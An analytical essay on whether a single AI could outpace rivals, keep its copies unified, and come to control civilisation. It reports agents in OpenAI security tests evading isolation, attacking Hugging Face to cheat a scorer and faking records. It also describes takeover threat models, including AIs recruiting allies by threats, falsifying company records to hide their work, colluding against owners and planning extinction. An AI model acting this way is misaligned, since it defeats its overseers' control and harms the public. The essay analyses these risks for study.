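The United States had no nuclear rival for four years but failed to dominate the world, partly because it had few bombs and didn't try to conquer everyone with them. An AI might have neither limitation, so the history of the bomb is a weaker precedent than it looks. Resisting also isn't always quicker than attacking, as the slow spread of software patches shows. Still, the dissertation is right that the size of a lead matters less than whether it lasts long enough for the leader to exploit it.

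Takahashi looks at the same step more abstractly. He describes four possible futures:

- One AI gains a decisive advantage.
- Several superintelligent AIs hold each other in check, or treaties do, though a single winner could still emerge later.
- AIs reach a limit before any of them can dominate, and form an ecosystem of systems that depend on one another.
- AI never works autonomously at a human level.

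Takahashi assumes that inventions spread after a certain time and that imbalances of power usually even out. His main reason for doubting that a single AI would win is that extra compute often helps very little. Suppose an AI is trying to predict a rival's moves, and each further step ahead multiplies the possibilities by ten. It then needs ten times as much compute to see one more step. A leader with 80 per cent of the world's compute has four times as much as everyone else together, but would see only about 0.6 of a step further. Takahashi concludes that an AI would need an advantage of several orders of magnitude to be safe from surprises. He also notes that an AI trying to redesign its own hardware would have to wait for physical experiments, however fast it could think.

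An AI probably doesn't have to foresee everything to beat rivals that foresee a little less. A chess program that looks slightly further ahead than its opponent wins far more often than it loses. But a small advantage over a long series of contests doesn't guarantee winning the last one, and the argument that one AI would outrun all the others needs something close to a guarantee.

Despite his doubts, Takahashi allows that an AI might gain a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before the others could catch up, which he calls a frozen accident. He also suggests that whether one superintelligence emerges or several may depend on designers' ability to limit an AI's tendency to acquire resources.

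### The leading developers in late 2026

Among publicly available models, no company's are pulling far ahead of the others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's previous model had scored 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equalled roughly four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

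In other rankings too, which company is ahead depends on the test and on how much the user is willing to pay. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting, and that one step lower the top models are tied at 62. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the company's own model 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost.

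The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models, which limits how far any company or government can fall behind, because it can download one and start from there. This protection lasts only as long as somebody with a nearly competitive model keeps giving it away. A gap of a few months could also matter much more in future than it does now, as the example of the six-month delay shows.

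Revenue growth has been much less even. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). If two companies started level and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the faster one would have 89 per cent of their combined revenue after two years. Since revenue pays for compute, this is the nearest thing in current data to the growth-rate model. Tenfold growth can't go on for long, though. A company with revenue of $30 billion would reach $30 trillion after three years, about the size of the whole US economy. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up anything like its earlier rate once it makes up most of the industry's revenue.

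Public models may also be a poor guide to the true gap between AI companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. One of them may be Fable 5.2, which came out a few days after the article. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI and Google had in-house at the same time, so they can't tell whether the companies' unreleased models are as evenly matched as their public ones.

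### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on whether a lead feeds on itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A speed-up that large was more than many specialists had expected. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.)

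METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of the change, perhaps 80 per cent. It saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

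To a defender of the single-AI argument, this looks like the start of Yudkowsky's loop inside one company. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the growth in test scores, depending on the method of analysis. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez cites, argues that one of the models made a one-off jump because it came from a much larger training run. He gets a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. Rodriguez replies that METR could publish only the test scores, and that its unpublished evidence had made it more confident.

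METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. That figure is more relevant to whether there would be a single winner. It could mean that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than other companies did.

If Anthropic had moved at twice its old speed for a year while an equally good rival kept to the old speed, Anthropic would now be ahead by a year of progress at the old speed. Its public models don't show a lead that large. Either the rivals have sped up too, or Anthropic started from further back, or the lead is in models that nobody outside the company has seen. Only the last explanation would favour a single winner, and it can't be tested with public data.

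The study also suggests how much of the extra effort fails to speed up progress. Staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. Self-reports like these are unreliable, but bottlenecks could also explain part of the difference. A commenter on Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* describes the extreme case, in which half of the work isn't coding and can't be sped up, so even infinitely fast coding could at most double the output. Such limits would keep *p* down, but they would weaken as AI took over the non-coding work.

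How soon that happens may depend on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks about a third as long. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

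Choosing what to work on is this kind of task, so human researchers still matter. Their role makes several winners more likely, because researchers talk to each other, change employers and start companies. An AI that could do their part of the work would remove one of the main ways ideas now spread.

Another way for developers to copy each other's improvements is already narrowing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying that publication risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He presented this as a matter of safety as well as business, because he thinks a faster race would be more dangerous. In the copying model, the company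 is trying to keep *c* low. This suggests it thinks its methods could help rivals with different systems, which counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's doubt that AIs could exchange improvements.

Selling an AI can help competitors keep up, because other developers can use it for their own research, much as other manufacturers could buy a steam engine. The models that account for much of Anthropic's latest acceleration were not for sale during METR's study. A company that wanted to outrun everyone would have a reason to keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

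Even the leader may not know exactly how fast it is progressing. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached its own early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private data. In November, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

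### What further acceleration would do to a lead

Rodriguez describes how the speed-up might keep growing. A company that made two years' worth of progress in one year might need only six months for the next two years' worth, then three months, then six weeks. If a leader follows this path and an equally good rival starts on it three months later, then after a year the leader has made two years of progress and the rival one and a half. After 22½ months, the leader has made eight years of progress and the rival five. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress has grown from half a year to three years.

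If the acceleration stopped after the first year, the same rival would stay half a year of progress behind. The facts that most favour a single winner are therefore about feedback. AI already does a good part of the research, and METR found nothing that would clearly stop it from doing more. But in the public record of the past few years, leads lasted weeks or months before a competitor caught up.

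The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, expects the feedback to get much stronger soon. In November 2026 everyone who wrote its latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If they are right, a lead of a few months in 2027 could matter more than any lead has so far. But the forecasts are about how fast AI will improve, and several developers could reach these capabilities within weeks of one another.

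The group's best-known scenario, AI 2027, doesn't have a simple winner either. In its darker ending, the leading American AI is well ahead of its Chinese rival but doesn't eliminate it. The two AIs make a deal and design a common successor, leaving the world with one AI.

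## Would many copies of one AI act as one agent?

The common successor in AI 2027's darker ending would still run as thousands or millions of copies, each with its own task and its own limited view of events. These copies all count as one agent in the single-AI argument, but they might make different choices, as identical twins do despite sharing a genome.

Copies of one AI could share the same goals and still fail to act as one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goals fail to do so. To avoid both, the copies would need compatible goals, enough communication to coordinate their actions, and some way of correcting or removing a copy that diverged. They could still differ in many other ways, since even Bostrom's singleton can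 contain agents with their own goals.

Copies with identical weights can still have conflicting goals. If training gives a model the aim of finishing whatever task its user sets, two copies with different tasks will have different goals and may compete for the same machine. The same can happen if each copy aims to keep itself running. An aim about the world, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would instead give every copy the same goal. Whether the copies act as one agent therefore depends on which kind of goal training produces, which nobody can currently determine reliably from the weights.

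### Copying without mutation

A human child typically has 60 to 70 mutations that neither parent had, and its cells collect more throughout life. No cell can check its whole genome against a clean original, but a computer can check a model's weights this way. It calculates a short number from the file, called a checksum, and compares it with the original's checksum. With a common 256-bit checksum, a damaged file has about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of matching by accident. If the checksums differ, the computer discards the file and fetches another.

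Random mutation, the original source of variation in living things, therefore hardly matters for an AI. Copies diverge because of what happens after they are made. One may spend a month negotiating with a power company while another defends a data centre, and each remembers only its own work. Copies may also have different instructions, and further training may deliberately change the weights of some of them. The system may redesign itself and replace its copies in stages, so that two versions run side by side. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies in exactly the same position can make different decisions.

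A checksum can't show which of two different memories is the right one, since neither is a copy of the other. The system could wipe every copy's memory each night, but that would lose whatever the copies had learned. Otherwise it would have to use other copies to inspect and judge the memories.

### Delay and bandwidth

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message needs at least 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, and the reply takes at least as long. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second would produce at least 20 tokens while it waits. This delay is far too long for copies on different continents to share every step of a calculation, but it would hardly hinder copies that only need to agree on a plan. Messages between Earth and Mars take between 3 and 22 minutes each way, so copies on Mars would have to make many decisions without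 consulting those on Earth.

Communication between the copies would be limited by how much each could read. If a million copies each wrote 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they would together produce 3.2 gigabits a second, a small part of what one 100-gigabit link can carry. But a copy that read 10,000 tokens a second could follow only 100 of the others. The copies would need summaries, and some of them would have to decide what the rest heard. Large organisations work this way too, which is one reason their leaders are often badly informed.

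Pooling what copies have learned in training is harder. If two data centres each trained a model the size of Kimi K3 and exchanged changes to all 2.8 trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each exchange would take about seven and a half minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Training involves many thousands of steps, so the data centres would have to compress the changes or exchange them rarely, and the two models would differ between exchanges.

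A broken connection would be worse than a slow one. Copies on each side would have to either wait, and perhaps lose an opportunity, or act without knowing what the others were doing. Because they are similar, they might guess each other's plans well, but if they guessed wrong, the two sides could make incompatible commitments before the connection returned.

### How bodies restrain their cells

The cells of a body nearly all carry the same genome, yet about one person in five develops cancer despite several layers of defence. Enzymes proofread new DNA and repair damage. A gene called TP53 can halt division or make a damaged cell kill itself. In most tissues, the tips of the chromosomes shorten at each division, which eventually stops a line of cells from dividing. Immune cells kill some of the remaining abnormal cells, which they recognise by fragments of protein on the surface. A tumour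 usually needs several mutations, often accumulated over decades, to get past these defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53 where people have one, which may help explain why they don't get more cancer despite their size.

An AI could imitate much of this. It could limit how long any copy runs, make a copy shut down when it fails a check, and set some copies to look for others that take too much compute. It would also have the advantage of a clean original to compare copies against. But the immune system has an advantage over an AI's guards, because tumour cells can't think. A deviant copy would be as clever as the copies guarding against it, and because it runs on the same weights, it would have a good idea of what they would look for.

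Each generation of bodies also starts afresh, and very few tumours carry over. Over millions of years, competition among bodies removed those with poor defences. A lone AI would have no competitors, so it would have to work out its defences in advance and keep them effective for as long as it lasted. If the chance of an irreparable split were 0.1 per cent a year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for a thousand years. The AI could get a similar fresh start by resetting every copy to one trusted version, if the copies agreed on which one.

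### An AI's own control problem

Redesign brings a danger that exact copying doesn't, because a new AI may be stronger than the one that built it and may want something else. The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, asked whether an AI would take that risk. He starts from a model called the jungle economy, in which the strong simply take what they want from the weak. Each person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and holds *f*(*s*) of the world's resources. There is one AI, which begins with no strength and wants only to make paperclips. Reaching strength *y* costs it *c*(*y*) and lets it take everything that weaker people hold. It therefore chooses *y* to maximise

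$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

Suppose everyone holds an equal share of a total of 1, and *c*(*y*) = *y*²/4. At a strength of ½, the AI takes 0.5 and uses up about 0.06. At full strength, it takes everything, uses up 0.25 and has 0.75 left. Each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, so the AI keeps increasing its strength until people have nothing.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would care about power rather than paperclips. If it switched the specialist on, the paperclip maker would face the same control problem that people face with AI and would expect to lose all its resources, so it does better never to do so. It can still build research AIs, which in this model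 have no power to take anything. Gans concludes that the paperclip maker would have to obtain its materials through trade, which would leave nobody worse off.

Gans considers two ways the paperclip maker might get around this problem. It might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had enough power, and would keep spending resources on getting more. The second possibility is more serious. An AI that could improve itself directly, and bind its future self to its original goals, would need no separate specialist, and the takeover would go ahead. Gans leaves open whether any AI could do that.

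Gans's result gives an AI little reason to avoid making exact copies, since copies with the same goal about the world would not turn against it, but it does give the AI a reason to avoid redesigning itself. Because the usual account of how one AI outruns the others relies on rapid redesign, an AI might have to choose between staying ahead and remaining one agent. An AI that failed to see the danger would redesign itself anyway. One that saw it might well take the risk if rivals were close behind, a situation Gans's model doesn't cover because its economy contains no rival AIs.

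### The case against stable singletons

A 2023 essay in Palladium magazine argues that no singleton could stay unified, however intelligent. One reason it gives is that any set of values relies on a picture of the world, and an agent that transforms the world makes its own picture out of date. The essay gives the example of liberty, which seemed a clear idea in eighteenth-century America but has since become ambiguous, partly through its own success. Copies facing a changed world would have to reinterpret their goals, and might do so in different ways.

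*Palladium* predicts occasional wars between the parts of a singleton. A very large agent needs specialised parts, much as a state needs an army and a tax office, and each part develops its own interests. Sometimes the agent can compare two technologies only by building both on a large scale, and the two projects then compete for land and materials. An outside enemy normally forces factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none. *Palladium* doesn't present these conflicts as reassuring for people, because it also predicts that the new forms of life will drive humanity extinct.

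Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spent years looking for a mathematical design for an AI that would provably keep its values and cooperate with its own copies. The *Palladium* essay takes the failure of that search, and results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as a sign that the obstacle is fundamental. That conclusion is too strong, because programmers regularly prove that particular programs will stop, even though no program can decide this for every possible program. Löb's theorem, which the essay also cites, even helps with cooperation. Researchers connected with MIRI used it in 2014 to show that two simple programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will. But those programs were tiny, and no one can prove much about how a model with trillions of weights will behave.

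The evidence from human history is also weaker than it looks, because governments can't read their officials' memories, restore corrupt officials from a backup or replace them all with copies of the most loyal one. An AI might be able to do all of these things with its copies. It could also take important decisions by majority vote. If each of three copies independently makes a certain kind of error 1 per cent of the time, a majority will make it only about once in 3,400 decisions. But if half of those errors come from a flaw that all three share, the majority will be wrong about once in 200 decisions. Error correction works extremely well on damaged files but much less well on bad judgement, because copies tend to misjudge things in the same way.

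*Palladium*'s point about specialised parts is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any copy being faulty. Copies could agree completely on the final goal and still fight over which project gets the next power station.

### Groups built from one model

Small experiments show that identical agents can easily misunderstand each other. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents in games that allow no discussion beforehand. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and the second must guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can signal with a light, which loses no points, or remove the wall, which loses 5. The light helps only if both players happen to read it the same way, so strangers do best to remove the wall and finish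 with 5 points.

Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53 per cent of games and averaged −0.75 points, while two copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 9 per cent and averaged 4.5. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 much better at choosing the safe option, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol rarely chose it.

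With a short written rule against relying on arbitrary codes, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 both scored 5 points in every game. But in a ten-round version, the same rule cut Grok's total from about 96 to 50, because the copies stopped working out a code as they played.

An AI planning a takeover could give its copies a code in advance or let them talk, but talking doesn't always help. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve small mazes alone and then with an identical copy, when each copy could see only about half the squares. Nearly all did worse with the copy, most of them clearly worse. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column and the other as column then row. OpenAI's o3 did better than most, and it spelled out a shared system in its first message.

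Copies of one AI can fail to coordinate because they are alike. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to make guesses that added up to a target number, and most groups never did. When the total was too low, the copies all guessed higher and overshot, then all swung back. If ten copies each add 5 to make up a shortfall of 10, the group ends up 40 too high. The copies needed to take different roles, but nothing in their shared design assigned those roles.

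More recent models sometimes work together without anyone asking them to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents built from one model a shared storage space that each could assume was its own. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation, and no instruction mentioned other agents. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs, and both agents with half of the calculation gave the right answer in 48. When the researchers removed a sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting, agents read one another's entries in 1 run of 50. A second team member who rebuilt the experiment independently got the same result. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5 read one another's entries in 2 runs of 50 and copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, largely because they seldom wrote anything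 down. Sharing weights did not guarantee that copies would work together, because this also depended on small habits such as writing things down and rechecking the workspace.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that, during security tests at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents set up a message board, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how to cheat the tests' automatic scorer. Some 95 per cent ran on a single unreleased model.

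Within a week the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. The agents developed rules for reserving shared files and vetoing plans, and later a way to prove who had written a message. When the board had too many entries to handle, some created personal mailboxes. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

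The agents seemed to act much like a single agent, but they sometimes disagreed. One agent promised to sacrifice its own task, tried to delay for two hours, and gave in after another pressed it to keep its word. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and took the silence as consent. Agents also overwrote one another's work and complained about it. Each had its own task to pass, so their goals overlapped but were not identical.

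The incident is probably better evidence of what this model's training encouraged than of how copies behave in general. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to read the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, mostly as small tests. An AI that tried to control its copies by inspecting their records would also have to deal with faked entries.

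The agents were active for days and the laboratory experiments were far shorter, so neither case tested whether copies with years of separate memories would diverge.

### Two ways to miscount

A system that looks like one agent could split into rivals. Suppose a cable fails while a new version is replacing an old one, and each version ends up with its own data centres and power stations. The old version may judge that the new one no longer pursues the original goal, and refuse to let it take over. Natural selection could then act again, on the differences between the two versions. They need not fight. Each would understand the other unusually well, which might make a settlement easier, but each would also know the other's weaknesses. A breakaway group with 1 per cent of the machines might not last a day, whereas an even split could leave two lasting powers.

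The opposite mistake is to count separate AIs as independent when they behave as one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely matched errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity.

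Forecasts show how much independence this removes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at *r*, their average is worth as much as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Three forecasters at 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people at 0.2 are worth 2.1. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise the first figure above 1.3.

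AIs can make the same mistakes without pursuing the same goals. Most of the potatoes in Ireland in 1845 were clones of a few varieties, and blight destroyed them together, but they were not acting as one agent. AIs with similar blind spots might likewise all miss the same attack without cooperating. The OpenAI incident is closer to a merger into one agent, because agents with separate tasks found one another and chose to work together. Hammond and colleagues use the term collusion for this kind of cooperation, where people wanted the agents to compete or stay apart.

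Competing companies often run copies of the same model, and some use it to protect their computers. If those copies began following one another's plans instead of their owners' instructions, they could control a large share of the world's compute without breaking into any of it.

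## Would civilisation's fate then rest on that one agent?

An AI that controlled most of the world's compute would still need people to supply electricity, repair its machines and build replacements. Whether the AI decided civilisation's future would depend on what it could get people to do, and on how soon it could manage without them.

### What data centres need from people

Electricity is the most urgent need. The backup generators at a large data centre usually have fuel for a day or two, and after that the building depends on the grid. Software runs much of the grid, so an AI could perhaps direct power to its own buildings and away from others, but it could not repair a fallen line or deliver diesel.

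Worn-out hardware would take longer to matter. If a tenth of the working servers broke down each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years, and only about one in eight would still work after 20. The AI would also need new chips, which are among the hardest things in the world to make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, and its factories rely on many specialised suppliers.

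Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, studied this dependence with a mathematical model of a human population and an AI population that affect each other's growth. Occasional shocks, such as a power failure or a flaw in shared weights, hit all copies of an AI at once, and the copies need repairs to survive. If only people can make the repairs, the AIs in the model can harm people but can't drive them extinct. A smaller human population can repair less, so the next shocks destroy more AIs, and people then recover. If people lost all ability to make repairs, and each AI generation had a 5 per cent chance of a shock, the AIs would have a 92 per cent chance of dying out within 50 generations.

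The AIs in this model don't plan, and they do their harm gradually. An AI that plans could do all its damage in a week, even if it broke down some years later for lack of repairs. Depending on people for repairs would give it a reason to keep some of them alive, but no reason to let them govern. It could keep its repair crews well paid while making every important decision itself.

### An army without bodies

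Holden Karnofsky thinks that the need for people would not hold AIs back for long. His essay in Cold Takes assumes an AI about as capable as a skilled person, and then counts how many copies its developer could run. He supposes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The hardware used for training could then run the AI for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

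This is about 300 million years of work, or several hundred million copies working for a year. They would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more hardware.

The result depends heavily on the two assumed figures. If training took 10,000 times less compute and each copy still needed the same amount to run, the developer could run only about 30,000 copies for a year, the workforce of a large company rather than a continent. Those copies could still earn money and multiply, but they would start from a much weaker position.

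Karnofsky accepts that switching off servers would make it harder for a hostile population of AIs to take over, but he describes how they might get round this. They could recruit human allies, by threatening them or promising to treat them well after the takeover, and these allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names. Or they could falsify a company's records so that its staff thought the AIs were working hard for the company when they were working for themselves. Either way, the AIs would be trying to establish a headquarters that nobody could shut down, where they could make money, design weapons and build robots. Once it was dangerous enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

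Karnofsky's main scenario involves AIs all over the economy that join forces against people. He doesn't think it would help much if rival companies and governments owned them, because he compares the resources of all the AIs with those of all the people. He comes closest to the single-AI argument when he considers a more cautious world, in which people let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the available compute. One AI that broke into some servers could then multiply with little competition. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Limiting the number of AIs could therefore leave more computers for the first one that escaped, unless people also guarded the unused ones.

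The essay deliberately assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and can coordinate to do it, and argues that they would be able to. Its weakest step is the one from a hidden headquarters to overwhelming military force, because the AIs would need factories and a great deal of material, and the construction would have to go unnoticed, or at least unopposed, until it was finished.

### Physical limits and extinction

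Sceptics focus on that step. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech scholar who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues that physical and economic limits stand in the way of an all-powerful AI in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He told his university that computer scientists understand AI's mechanisms but often misjudge its social and political effects.

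These limits count strongly against stories in which an AI becomes all-powerful as soon as it is clever enough. They count less against an AI that works through people. A data centre can't mine copper, but its owner can buy it from people who do. Economic limits also count less against the AIs in Karnofsky's story. An AI that produced nothing of value would soon lose its machines because somebody has to pay for the electricity, but these AIs earn money and could pay for it themselves.

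Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often works on national security, examined in more detail whether an AI could overcome the physical obstacles to causing human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate heating of the planet. One of them, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible to him than AI doom. After a pandemic, The Sociable reports, the AI would still have to reach isolated groups and kill the survivors. Heating the planet looks more thorough. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* quotes Vermeer's estimate that a few hundred megatons of certain gases could leave nowhere on Earth where people could survive.

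In all three cases, the AI would need to have the goal of causing extinction, gain access to the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone. Vermeer concludes that a plan would fail if any of these four were missing, though he adds that developers are creating these capabilities, even if unintentionally.

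A list of four requirements can be more reassuring than it should be, because meeting one can make others easier to meet. An AI that could deceive people on a large scale would also find it easier to get into power stations and to have people build the robots that would later maintain it. With an even chance of meeting each requirement, an AI would meet all four only about 6 per cent of the time if they were independent, but more often if they were linked in this way. It also wouldn't need to meet all four at the start. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that people who lost control would probably never regain it, so an AI could take billions of years to carry out its plan.

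The single-AI argument also should not be judged by whether an AI would cause extinction, because an AI could determine civilisation's future while everyone stayed alive. It would have to rule people, but it would not need to want to kill them or be able to do without them.

### Disrupting and ruling

In May 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline shut it down for several days after a ransomware attack by a criminal gang. The pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, and many petrol stations ran dry. The gang received about $4.4 million, and US investigators later recovered much of it. Stopping the fuel did not give the gang any say over American law, or even over who worked at the pipeline.

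Disruption can succeed with a single action, but a ruler has to get large numbers of people to do particular things every day, find out when they don't, and respond. An AI with most of the world's compute would be much better equipped for this than a gang. It could read messages, control payments, pay informers and hold millions of conversations at once. It couldn't run power stations by itself, but neither can dictators, and some have stayed in power for decades because enough people obeyed them.

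Workers at power stations and chip factories could weaken the AI by all refusing to work, but this would also weaken everyone who depended on its computers. A large city's shops have only a few days' food, and restocking them without computers would be very hard. The shops might run out of food at about the same time as the data centres ran out of fuel.

A boycott would also be hard to start. An engineer who walks out alone loses a wage and barely affects the AI, while everyone would share the benefit if the boycott worked. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem in their model, where some people take the trouble to repair only the AIs that help humans and others repair any AI. If everybody benefits equally from the results, the careful people gradually disappear, because only they take that trouble. If they gain enough extra for themselves, their behaviour spreads to everyone once their share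 of the population passes a critical level, but below that level they still die out. Resistance to a ruling AI might have a similar tipping point, and the AI would have strong reason to keep people from reaching it.

An AI that took over the world's computers would therefore probably go through a period in which it could disrupt almost anything but needed people to obey it to build or repair things. The period would end when machines under its control could run mines, power stations and chip factories. That might take a long time, since even experienced companies need years to build an advanced chip factory, but the AI could shorten the period by secretly preparing beforehand or by buying robots that people had already built. Until the period ended, people would have a chance to take back control. The final premise, about control of events, is therefore more plausible at the end of this period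 than at the beginning.

### What one ruler could prevent

If one agent came to rule, some of the worst problems of a divided world would disappear. Bostrom gives the example of arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows and which no country can safely quit on its own. He also mentions a race to colonise space, which according to a model by Robin Hanson would consume resources that everyone could have used. A third danger is that one state or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to exploit everyone else. Bostrom thinks a singleton formed before that happened could share the benefits of the technology more fairly. That advantage hardly applies to an AI that seizes the world's computers, because its takeover would be an example of the danger.

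His other example, from *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), is that ordinary competition could ruin the future without any war or accident. He imagines that people can scan their brains and run them as software, and that these software minds make many copies of themselves. The minds hire specialised modules to do arithmetic, then to handle language, and finally to make their personal decisions. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, minds stay conscious but do dull work all the time, because friendship, games and music no longer help anyone to compete.

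Bostrom claims that nothing in evolution rules out either outcome, though he doesn't predict them. If competition does lead there, he sees only two ways to prevent them. One is to keep the ruthlessly efficient minds from arising. He thinks this would fail, since some people alive today would gladly become such minds, and others might become them by learning or adding new abilities. A society that prevented every such change might have to ban experiments altogether.

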